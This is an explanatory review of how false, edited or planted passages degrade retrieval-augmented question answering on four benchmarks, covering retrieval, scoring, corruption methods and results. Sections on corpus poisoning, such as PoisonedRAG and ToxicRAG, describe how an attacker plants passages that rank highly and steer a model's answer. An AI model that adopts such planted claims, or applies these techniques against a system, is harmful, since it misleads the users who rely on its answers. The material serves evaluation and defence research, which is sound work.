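# How false or corrupted passages affect retrieval-based question answering on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ

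## What does a retrieval-based question answering system do, and what do the four benchmarks ask of it?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question from a large collection of text without being told where the answer is. A system for this task usually has two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever searches the collection and returns the few passages it scores as most relevant to the question. The generator, which in current systems is a large language model, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. This combination is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, give the usual reasons for building such a system: updating a language model with new facts is expensive, models on their own produce confident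 falsehoods, and users can check retrieved documents but not a model's memory.

Those reasons hold only as long as the passages are true. To test what happens when some are false, researchers take existing sets of questions and alter or add to the passages that systems use to answer them. Four widely used sets, or benchmarks, are TriviaQA (general trivia), SQuAD (questions about encyclopedia paragraphs), HotpotQA (questions that need two documents) and BioASQ (biomedicine). They differ so much in how they were built that the same accuracy can mean quite different things on each.

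### From question to answer

A language model cannot read millions of documents each time someone asks a question, so engineers cut the documents into short passages beforehand. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and cut the rest into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with the title of its article in front.

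The retriever then needs a way to rank them. The traditional way is keyword matching. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The newer way uses embeddings: a neural network turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors close to each other. Karpukhin and colleagues trained two such networks, one for questions and one for passages, each with an output of 768 numbers. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors:

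sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_P(p)

Here E_Q(q) is the vector of question q and E_P(p) is the vector of passage p. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products to get the passage's score. Since a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to encode the question and look up the k passages with the highest scores.

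The networks learn what "relevant" means from examples. Each training example has a question, one passage p⁺ that answers it and several passages p⁻ that do not, and training minimises

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ⁻)) ) ]

The loss falls as the answering passage's score rises relative to the scores of the other passages, called negatives. In the best version, the negatives were the answering passages for other questions in the same training batch, plus passages that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer.

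Take the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which Karpukhin and colleagues use as an illustration. Suppose the collection has a passage about the actor Sala Baker, best known for playing "the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy. BM25 finds the title of the trilogy in it, but finds the same words in a great many other passages, and "bad guy" matches nothing. An embedding model that places "bad guy" near "villain" scores the passage highly, and it makes the top k. The system puts it into the prompt along with its neighbours in the ranking, and the generator writes "Sauron". (A careless generator might write "Sala Baker".)

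No step in this chain checks whether a passage is true. The system is trained to favor passages that look like they answer the question, and a passage that names the wrong villain looks nearly as much like an answer as a correct passage does.

The last step has changed most over the years. Karpukhin and colleagues passed up to 100 passages to a reader, a smaller network that could only pick out a stretch of text from one of them. According to *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), two later systems, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, generated the answer instead and did better. In a setup typical of recent work, Perçin and colleagues put the top five documents, each cut to 100 words, into the prompt of a general-purpose language model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The wording of the prompt also matters. The template in *RobustQA* (Han, Qi and colleagues, 2023) begins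 with an instruction to answer from the given passages, so a model that repeats a falsehood from one of them is following that instruction.

The generator can draw on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, as well as on the passages. Perçin and colleagues separate the two by running each model without passages (the "closed-book" condition), with only correct documents (the "oracle" condition), and with whatever the retriever returns. Closed-book scores were poor predictors of oracle scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was the best of their three models when given correct documents, although its closed-book results varied across datasets. Recalling facts and using a passage seem to be partly separate abilities, and they conflict when the passage is false.

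### The four benchmarks

All four benchmarks can be used for two tasks. In the reading task, the experimenter supplies the passage and the model only has to find the answer in it. In the open-domain task, the system has to find the passage first.

**TriviaQA** (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A short example is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" (Jack Higgins). After gathering the questions, Joshi, Choi and colleagues looked for evidence by searching Bing for each question and collecting Wikipedia pages for the things it mentions. They kept the documents that contained the answer string, which left about six per question, with an average length of 2,895 words. A document can contain the answer string without answering the question. An annotator found the evidence sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia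 questions and 75.4% of the web questions, so a fifth to a quarter of the questions lack proper support even before any passages are corrupted.

In a sample of 200 TriviaQA answers, nearly 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. These were mostly names of people, places and things, which are easy to swap for other names of the same kind. Joshi and colleagues also released an unfiltered set of 110,495 questions for open-domain work. Karpukhin and colleagues used that set but searched Wikipedia instead of the Bing documents. Studies that use TriviaQA can therefore differ in whether their systems read long web pages or 100-word blocks of Wikipedia text.

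**SQuAD.** For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read a single Wikipedia paragraph, then write up to five questions about it and highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. "What causes precipitation to fall?" (gravity) makes sense without the paragraph, but "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" could be about any university, because it doesn't name the one the paragraph describes.

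Karpukhin and colleagues call SQuAD "not ideal" for open-domain use because many of its questions are like the second one. They also note that its questions and paragraphs share many words, since the workers wrote with the text in front of them. The interface blocked copying and urged workers to use their own words, but the overlap remained. That overlap helps keyword search, and SQuAD was the only one of their five datasets on which BM25 beat the embedding retriever.

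**HotpotQA.** Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needed both. Each of the 112,779 questions comes with its two gold paragraphs and the sentences that support the answer. One question is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The first paragraph identifies the player as Buddy Hield, and the second gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. That answer comes from an October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Players change teams, so a model trained on more recent text may give an answer that contradicts an uncorrupted passage.

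In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required a chain of this kind and 27% required comparing two things, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. About 6% required only one of the paragraphs.

HotpotQA has two official settings. In the distractor setting, the model gets two gold paragraphs and eight distractors that a keyword search returned for the question, all shuffled together. In the full-wiki setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

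**BioASQ** began as an EU-funded challenge, as described in *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*. It has run every year since 2012, so the benchmark keeps growing. According to Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023) in *BioASQ-QA*, biomedical experts write a question from their own work, search PubMed (the main index of the biomedical literature), select articles and mark the relevant snippets. They then write the answer from the snippets rather than from personal experience. Since 2016 they have used only abstracts.

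Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, count 5,729 training questions and 280 new test questions, of four types:

| Type | Questions | Example | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1,606 | Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites? | yes or no |
| Factoid | 1,766 | Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? | one name |
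| List | 1,201 | Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors? | several names |
| Summary | 1,436 | How does dabigatran therapy affect aPTT in patients with atrial fibrillation? | none, only a paragraph |

The experts avoid controversial questions and questions without a clear answer in the literature, so before any false passages are introduced, BioASQ material should contain less real disagreement than medicine does. Most questions can also be answered from different sets of articles. When a second expert worked on the same question, the two chose largely different articles but reached the same or very similar answers. The 2026 data list about ten relevant documents per question on average, against two gold paragraphs in HotpotQA, so a single false abstract would often compete with true ones, provided the retriever finds them.

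### Why reading and open-domain results do not mix

Having to search for passages greatly reduces accuracy, even when none are false or corrupted. Karpukhin and colleagues cite earlier work in which exact match on SQuAD (the share of answers identical to the reference) fell from above 80% to below 40% once the system had to find the paragraph itself. On HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues got 45.5% exact match with distractors and 25.2% on full Wikipedia, using the same reader. Nearly all of the loss was on chain questions, which dropped from 43.4% to 19.8% on the development set, while comparison questions dropped only from 48.6% to 43.9%. Chain questions are harder to search for because they don't name their second subject, while comparison questions usually name both.

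BioASQ now runs the two tasks side by side. In Phase A+ systems find their own evidence, and in Phase B they also get material selected by experts. In the 2026 preliminary results, the best scores on list questions across the four test batches ranged from 0.361 to 0.654 with the experts' material and from 0.234 to 0.484 without it. Scores on yes/no questions differed much less. The best systems had a perfect score in every batch of Phase B and at least 0.935 in Phase A+. Yes/no questions are poorly suited to measuring the damage from corrupted passages, because a model that ignores the passages and guesses at random still gets about half of them right.

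MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) is a further source of confusion. This 2019 collection puts all four benchmarks, among others, into a common format of question, context and answer, so one program can run the same experiment on all of them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, keeping each context to around 100 words. But Han and colleagues point out that the MRQA samples were not created for open-domain use. Their own version of BioASQ has 1,956 questions and requires a search of 37,406,880 passages. It leaves out yes/no and summary questions because their method needs an answer that appears as a piece of text in a passage. The two studies' BioASQ results are therefore hardly comparable.

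False passages widen the gap between reading tests and open-domain tests. In a reading test, the experimenter can alter the only passage the model sees, whereas in an open-domain test, a planted passage must outrank millions of others to be retrieved, and may then appear in the prompt alongside true ones. A large drop in accuracy on a reading test therefore shows how a model handles a false passage it is given, but not how often that passage would be retrieved.

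### How the answers get their marks

Rajpurkar and colleagues set the two traditional measures, which TriviaQA and HotpotQA took over. Exact match is the percentage of responses identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If precision P is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response, then

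F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With several reference answers the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

Both measures suit a reader that copies out a short phrase. A language model tends to reply in sentences, and "Precipitation falls because of gravity" fails exact match if the reference answer is "gravity". Studies with language models therefore often use answer-string accuracy, which counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Kim and colleagues call this accuracy, and Perçin and colleagues call it Match. The first two rows below use a pair of phrases that Rajpurkar and colleagues give as a typical example of two people wording the same answer differently.

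| Reference answer | Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Answer string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| movement of the monsoon trough | monsoon trough | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| gravity | wind, not gravity | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Exact match is strict enough to mark many human answers wrong. Human answers on the SQuAD test set scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, mostly because one person had included a few words that another left out. Answer-string accuracy is too lenient, as the last row shows. This matters a good deal when passages are false, because a model that has read one true and one false passage may well mention both answers, and its response is still scored as correct.

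All three measures also depend on how many versions of an answer the answer key accepts. TriviaQA accepts the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for an answer, and BioASQ's experts supply synonyms where they can, such as "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2". The official BioASQ challenge uses different measures. It scores factoid questions by mean reciprocal rank, in which a system submits a ranked list of answers and gets 1 point if the right one comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. A factoid score of 0.5 in the challenge is therefore not equivalent to 50% accuracy on the other three benchmarks.

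## How are passages corrupted for a test, and how is the damage measured?

Researchers who test with false passages must decide how to make a passage false, at what point to add it to the system, and which replies count as failures. Studies differ on all three, so their percentages are often not comparable, even when they use the same benchmark.

### Six replacements for one passage

Take the TriviaQA question "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" and suppose the retriever returns this sentence: "The Eagle Has Landed is a 1975 thriller by the British writer Jack Higgins." An experimenter could replace it in any of these ways:

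| Kind | What the model reads instead | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | The Eagle Has Landed is a 1975 thriller by the British writer Ken Follett. | Yes |
| Number change | The Eagle Has Landed is a 1957 thriller by the British writer Jack Higgins. | Yes, but only about the year |
| Negation | The Eagle Has Landed is a 1975 thriller, but Jack Higgins did not write it. | Yes, but it names no other author |
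| Rewriting by a language model | Ken Follett spent months on research for The Eagle Has Landed, and its success in 1975 made him famous. | Yes, throughout |
| Distractor | Michael Caine stars in the 1976 film of The Eagle Has Landed. | No |
| Irrelevant passage | Gravity causes precipitation to fall. | No |

The number change is harmless here because the question asks for the author. It would do damage if the question asked for the year.

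*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls entity substitution the most popular way to test how models handle passages that conflict with their parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their software keeps only the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another entity, which now counts as the correct answer.

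The choice of replacement name depends on what the experimenter wants to test. In one example, the original passage says that Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. A *corpus substitution* replaces him with the fashion designer Mary Quant, a name of the same type drawn from the dataset's other answers. A *popularity substitution* also keeps the type but selects the name by how many people look it up on Wikipedia. A *type swap* deliberately makes the passage nonsensical by using a different type of name, such as the United Nations. An *alias substitution* uses another name for the same person, "Simon Peter", so the passage stays true.

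These edits damage the text as well as the facts. Human graders judged 84% of the corpus substitutions grammatical, against 98% of the original passages, and they picked out the intended answer in 82% of cases against 91%. Some of the accuracy lost after a substitution may therefore come from clumsy text. The alias condition gives an idea of how much. Even when the new name meant the same thing, the model gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. (In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were really the original answer in other words, which exact match had marked wrong.)

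Longpre and colleagues worked with Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, and NewsQA, a set about news articles. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, applied the same idea to SQuAD and TriviaQA, and got a usable result for only 56.7% of 174,640 questions. Most often, a question failed because the software did not recognise its answer as a name. By their counts, this ruled out 35% of SQuAD questions and 24% of the TriviaQA questions that had a passage. A substitution test therefore covers a non-random part of each benchmark, and covers less of SQuAD, with its phrase-like answers, than of TriviaQA, with its names. The method should suit BioASQ even less, because its yes/no and summary questions have no name to swap, and name types designed for news and encyclopedia text do not include genes or drugs.

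Some of the altered passages would also make a careful reader suspicious. In one TriviaQA passage, the software replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout, so the actor David Soul came from "Amritsar, Illinois" and a team was called the Amritsar White Sox.

Experimenters often change numbers and negate statements with simple rules too. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) changed "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles" and negated the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th President.

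Newer tests tend to have a language model write the false passage. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used a model to write three passages of similar length for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a planted false answer, and one that supports neither. Software then checked that the false passage contained the planted answer and not the true one. The model wrote 96.8% of the false passages from scratch, and the rest came from number changes and name swaps. Writing a passage from scratch avoids leftovers like "Amritsar, Illinois", but unlike substitution, it can change more than the answer. The new passage may also be more direct or better written than the original, and either difference could affect whether the tested model follows it.

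Distractors and irrelevant passages contain nothing false, so they are useful as controls. If accuracy falls as far with an irrelevant passage as with a false one, the loss comes from the missing gold passage, not the falsehood.

### Editing passages after retrieval and poisoning the collection

Longpre and colleagues bypassed the retriever at test time and gave the altered passage directly to the model. Lai and Huang also supplied the passages themselves. Fasolino let the retriever run and then edited what it returned, as an attacker could after breaking into the part of a real system that stores or delivers the passages.

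Corpus poisoning requires less access, because the attacker only has to get a document into the collection. It is also where most of the security research is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count 64 works that mainly present attacks, and in 42 of them the attacker plants material before retrieval. The planted text then has two jobs, as in the attack PoisonedRAG, whose passages have to rank highly for a question and also steer the answer. The chance of success is a product:

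P(false answer) = P(false passage retrieved) × P(false answer adopted | false passage retrieved)

If the retriever returns a planted passage for 60 of 100 questions and the model repeats its false answer for 27 of those 60, the adoption rate is 45%, but the attack succeeds on only 27% of all questions. An experimenter who edits passages after retrieval ensures that the model receives a corrupted passage for every question, and so measures only the adoption rate.

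*ToxicRAG* (2026) defines one measure for the whole process, from retrieval to reply, and one for retrieval alone. Its attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the reply adopts the planted claim but did not do so with a clean collection. The clean comparison is needed because a model sometimes makes the same mistake without planted documents. Its poison retrieval rate is the share of questions with at least one planted document among the top k. This rate counts any planted document, including one written for a different question, so it can overstate how often questions retrieve the documents planted for them. When it does, dividing the attack success rate by it underestimates the adoption rate.

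It would also be a mistake to multiply the retrieval rate from a poisoning study by the adoption rate from a reading test. The model may adopt a false passage's answer less often when true passages appear beside it, or more often when several of the retrieved passages are the attacker's.

The formula also leaves out damage that can occur even when the system doesn't adopt the false claim. A planted passage takes up one of the k places and may push out a gold passage. The effect of this depends on the benchmark. *The RAT* (2026) models retrieval success, abstention and answer success separately. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, answers were often right even after retrieval had failed, because each question had only two possible answers. On HotpotQA, where a system must find all the necessary documents, success depended much more on retrieval, so a planted passage could do harm there even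 if the system ignored its claim.

### Counting the damage

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, first with clean passages and then with corrupted ones. It gets 80 right with the clean passages. With the corrupted ones, 50 of those 80 answers stay right, 18 change to the planted answer, 8 become abstentions and 4 are wrong in some other way. Of the 20 questions it did not get right at first, it now gets 2 right.

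| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 80 − (50 + 2) | 28 points |
| Fooled rate | (18 + 8 + 4) / 80 | 37.5% |
| Attack success rate, among the 80 | 18 / 80 | 22.5% |
| Abstention, among the 80 | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Memorization ratio | 50 / (50 + 18) | 73.5% |

The accuracy drop is a net figure, the 30 losses minus the two lucky gains, and it depends on how many questions the model could answer to begin with. The fooled rate corrects for this by dividing the losses by the number of questions the model had answered correctly. Fasolino's earlier analysis divided by all questions instead, which would give 30% here.

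The choice of denominator matters even more for the attack success rate. Over all 100 questions, the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 36%, because the 18 questions answered wrongly both before and after the corruption may now have the planted answer too. That change would not affect the accuracy drop or the fooled rate.

The last row shows the measure that Longpre and colleagues use. It compares how often the model keeps its original answer with how often it gives the substitute, leaving out the 12 abstentions and other errors. A model that often gives neither answer when passages conflict with its knowledge can therefore still get a high ratio.

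Abstention needs its own row because people disagree about its value. Someone with a medical question is better off with "not enough information" than with a false answer, but the fooled rate counts the two the same way. The attack success rate counts abstention as a complete success for the defender, which can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which aim to produce a chosen false answer, from attacks on availability, which aim to make the system refuse or fail. An attack success rate based on planted answers does not measure whether attacks on availability succeed.

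In one set of runs in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the full set of defences cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to zero, but the disruption rate rose from 52.8% to 88.4%. The defended system had mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. It also withheld answers on 73% of clean records. For this reason, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests each question with a sufficient and an insufficient passage, and treats abstention as correct only with the insufficient one.

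In recent studies, another language model often sorts the replies into these categories. Lai and Huang had a second model re-sort 200 replies, and it agreed with the first on 92.0%. Agreement can be much worse when the judge gives a grade. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models turned structured data, some of it false, into sentences, and two other models rated how closely the sentences matched the data on a scale from 1 to 5. One judge took off 0.049 points for false data and the other took off 0.177, on identical sentences. Both penalties are small and come from a different task, but the second is more than three times the first.

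### An experiment that had to be repeated

Fasolino's study is a replacement for an earlier version of the same experiment, in which the condition labelled "no corruption" contained a corrupted passage.

The system was small enough to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. For each question, the retriever returned three passages from a pool of 19,597 FEVER evidence sentences and ten passages that Fasolino wrote because the FEVER sentences were often too terse. A program then altered some of the returned passages by entity swap, number swap or negation before they reached the generator, a compressed (4-bit) version of Llama 3.1 8B. The generator was instructed to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

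In the first version, the program received the share p of passages to corrupt and turned it into a number of passages with the formula

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

The number of corrupted passages can never be zero, so a request for no corruption produced one corrupted passage, as did a request for one third. In the supposedly clean runs, the model wrote that the context placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", which revealed the corruption. Fourteen answers had changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, a difference that a reviewer found too lopsided to be chance.

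The new version has 1,911 answers: 1,323 from attempts to corrupt passages (three rules, three requested amounts, 49 question slots and three random draws) and 588 from four control conditions. When the actual amount of corruption was zero, two sets of answers to the same prompts had 115 and 114 correct out of 147.

Fasolino also recorded which edits the program had actually made, and this exposed a second problem. A rule can only change a passage that has something to change, and few FEVER sentences contain a suitable number. When Fasolino requested three corrupted passages, the number rule altered all three in only 6% of attempts, the entity rule in 29% and the negation rule in 37%. Sorted by what the program really did, the results are:

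| Passages actually altered | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled rate | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| 95% interval of the fooled rate | 0.0–1.3% | 25.0–47.6% | 40.1–66.5% | 51.5–92.0% |
| Abstention | 31.3% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Reply contains planted value | 0.0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Number of attempts | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |

The fooled rate rises steeply, but when all three passages are altered, much of the damage consists of refusals to answer. Abstentions reach 62.9%, while planted values appear less often than with two altered passages. An abstention does not show that the model rejected the false passage, because 57.6% of the replies that repeated a planted value also declined to commit to an answer.

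Some of the rise across the columns may come from the questions and not from the number of false passages. The columns contain different mixes of questions, because the rules can edit the passages retrieved for some questions but not for others. In the first column, where the model saw unaltered passages, it abstained on 31.3% of questions, against 12.2% in the ordinary clean condition. Questions with nothing to edit were apparently harder to answer from their passages.

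Fasolino withdrew an earlier claim that entity swaps do the most damage and negations the least. The new fooled rates are still in that order (40.1% for entities, 37.4% for numbers and 26.6% for negations), but the differences are all within the uncertainty, and the corruption rules made different numbers of edits. The difference is clearer in the replies, which contained a swapped name or number 15.2% of the time and an inserted negation 1.1% of the time, though the automatic check probably misses some negations.

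The prompt's instructions affected the control results. Without any passages, and with permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly, against 77.6% with clean passages. It could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, for example, but replied "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages did not mention it. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Retrieval therefore did not help on these questions even when the passages were clean, though the six-point gap is not exact because the test without passages needs a different prompt. Forbidding the model to use its own knowledge also removes the most obvious protection against a false passage.

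The 49 question slots contain only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, and only one small model was tested. Nobody checked the automatic scoring against human judgement. For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to TriviaQA or BioASQ. But the two faults Fasolino found could easily occur in other studies, and readers can rule them out only if a study reports a true zero and the number of edits that took effect.

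### When following a false passage counts as correct

The earlier passage credits Ken Follett with *The Eagle Has Landed*. If the model replies "Ken Follett", the answer counts as wrong in a robustness test because it is false, but as right in a faithfulness test because it agrees with the passage.

| Reply | Faithfulness test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Follett | Right | Wrong |
| Jack Higgins | Wrong | Right |
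| Not enough information | Wrong | Abstention |
| The passage names Ken Follett, but the author is Jack Higgins. | Right by answer string | Right by answer string |

The last reply is probably the one most people would want. It passes both tests if the reply only has to contain the answer string, but fails both if it has to match the answer exactly.

The best-known faithfulness test of this kind is the counterfactual task in *FaithEval* by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024). They took about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, for instance that wood is magnetic. The task counts this wrong option as correct. GPT-4o scored 96.3% without a passage and 47.5% with one, which Ming and colleagues describe as a sharp decline. But the first figure is the share of true answers, while the second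 is the share of planted ones. In a robustness test, 47.5% would be the attack success rate, and lower would be better. The share of true answers with the false passage can't be calculated from this figure, because GPT-4o may also have picked another wrong option.

This affects models' safety ratings. The testing platform *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) includes FaithEval in its hallucination score, so a model loses points if it refuses to accept that wood is magnetic.

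Scoring faithfulness makes more sense than this example suggests. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that models should be able to give answers that fit the context they receive, even if those answers are factually wrong. Someone who asks what a contract or a novel says wants to know what is in the text. Longpre and colleagues add that facts change. If Buddy Hield, whose team was the subject of the HotpotQA question, has moved since the model was trained, the model should rely on the passage that contradicts its memory. A model often can't tell an updated passage from a false one by the text alone. *FIDES* (2026) accordingly treats any loss of accuracy on edited passages as a failure to follow the evidence, and calls this the standard way to measure faithfulness.

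Lai and Huang take the opposite position and count the true answer as correct even when they prompt the model to prioritize the passage. Longpre and colleagues make an exception to their own rule for nonsensical type swaps, where they write that a model may have good reason to doubt the passage. When they replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. They consider this partial protection against misinformation.

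Differences in the instructions explain much of the disagreement. FaithEval instructs the model to answer based only on the context, so a model that gives the planted answer has followed its instructions, and it seems odd to call that a failure of robustness. The same answer is plainly a failure if the model is told that the passage may be wrong and asked for the truth.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, ran both versions with the same questions and false passages. On NQ-Swap, which consists of Natural Questions with substituted names, Qwen3-32B scored 63.0% under the strict prompt, where the planted answer counted as correct, and 27.0% under the truth-seeking prompt, where the true answer counted. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and answer key used. Even when the prompt asked for the truth, 57.9% of the replies from five models on three sets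 of false passages gave the planted answer, and 25.8% gave the true one.

The wording of the prompt can also have unintended effects. Lai and Huang found that o4-mini gave the planted answer for 33.9% of older news questions when it could use its own knowledge, and for 87.0% when the prompt asked it to check the passage but treat it as the primary basis for the answer.

FaithEval's other two tasks avoid the dispute because both sides agree on the correct reply. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should say "unknown". In the other, two passages disagree and the model should say "conflict". Both tasks use material from all four benchmarks. On the conflict task, OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89.35%, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%.

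Ming and colleagues also checked whether the instruction to report conflicts does any harm when the passages are clean. These are the accuracies without and with the instruction:

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86% → 86% | 87% → 86% |
| SQuAD | 93% → 95% | 95% → 93% |
| HotpotQA | 89% → 86% | 89% → 85% |
| BioASQ | 90% → 85% | 84% → 77% |

With about 150 questions per benchmark, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Still, both models' scores fell most on BioASQ and barely changed on TriviaQA, so a warning may lower scores on biomedical questions by several points even if it has no effect on trivia.

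## How far does accuracy fall on TriviaQA and SQuAD when passages are false?

Most TriviaQA and SQuAD questions need one fact from one passage, so they are the simplest test of how false passages affect a model. On TriviaQA, when one false passage is added to five retrieved ones, models miss about 10% to 37% of the questions they previously answered correctly. When the false passage is the only one and the prompt restricts the model to it, small models repeat its answer 58% to 76% of the time. The effect on SQuAD is harder to summarize because its best-known corruption test, from 2017, uses a misleading sentence that doesn't contradict the right answer, and the newest results come from paragraphs with missing information but no false statements.

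### One added sentence on SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models with high SQuAD scores understood what they read by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," BiDAF, a leading model of the time, changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

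They made these sentences in four steps:

1. Software altered the question so that it was about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
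4. Crowdworkers corrected the English, and other crowdworkers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the real answer.

This could leave several usable sentences for one question. In the milder version of the test, Jia and Liang added one of them at random. In the harsher version they tried them all on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 questions:

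| | Original paragraph | Random sentence | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human score in the last column looks worse than it should because it takes the worst of up to five attempts, and people make occasional mistakes on any paragraph. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

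The added sentences affected the models least when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. Of the questions that BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Short questions were also less affected, because changing one word can leave the added sentence with almost nothing in common with a short question, while it still overlaps heavily with a long one. This suggests that the models picked the sentence most similar to the question and copied a phrase of the right type from it. Even ten-word strings of gibberish, which a search program assembled from common words and words in the question, lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

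Retraining BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences raised its F1 on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, F1 dropped to 39.2. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar fake names.

Researchers still use these data, for example in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026). But the 39-point fall is a poor guide to how false passages affect accuracy. Jeff Dean's jersey number has no bearing on who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, so the added sentence acts as an invented distractor. The 2017 models also had to copy their answers from the paragraph, so they couldn't answer from memory.

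### SQuAD paragraphs with the answer removed

Current language models read SQuAD paragraphs very well. What they often fail to do is notice that a paragraph no longer has the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, from October 2026, tests this with a benchmark called PFaithBench. For its SQuAD part, a language model rewrote paragraphs to remove or blur the words that support the answer and left the rest mostly alone. Two postgraduate students checked the results and kept 762 of 1,000. The prompt instructs models to answer only from the passage and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Here are six of the 39 results:

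| Model | Correct with full paragraph | Answers anyway when the answer is missing | Abstains although the answer is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 94.4% | 26.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning | 95.8% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 37.4% | 6.7% | 54.1% |

Gemma 4 31B did best on both tasks together, answering correctly with the full paragraph and abstaining with the blurred one for 75.3% of the questions. Reasoning before answering doubled the rate at which Qwen3.6 27B answered without evidence, but lowered Qwen3.5 9B's rate from 30.8% to 18.1%.

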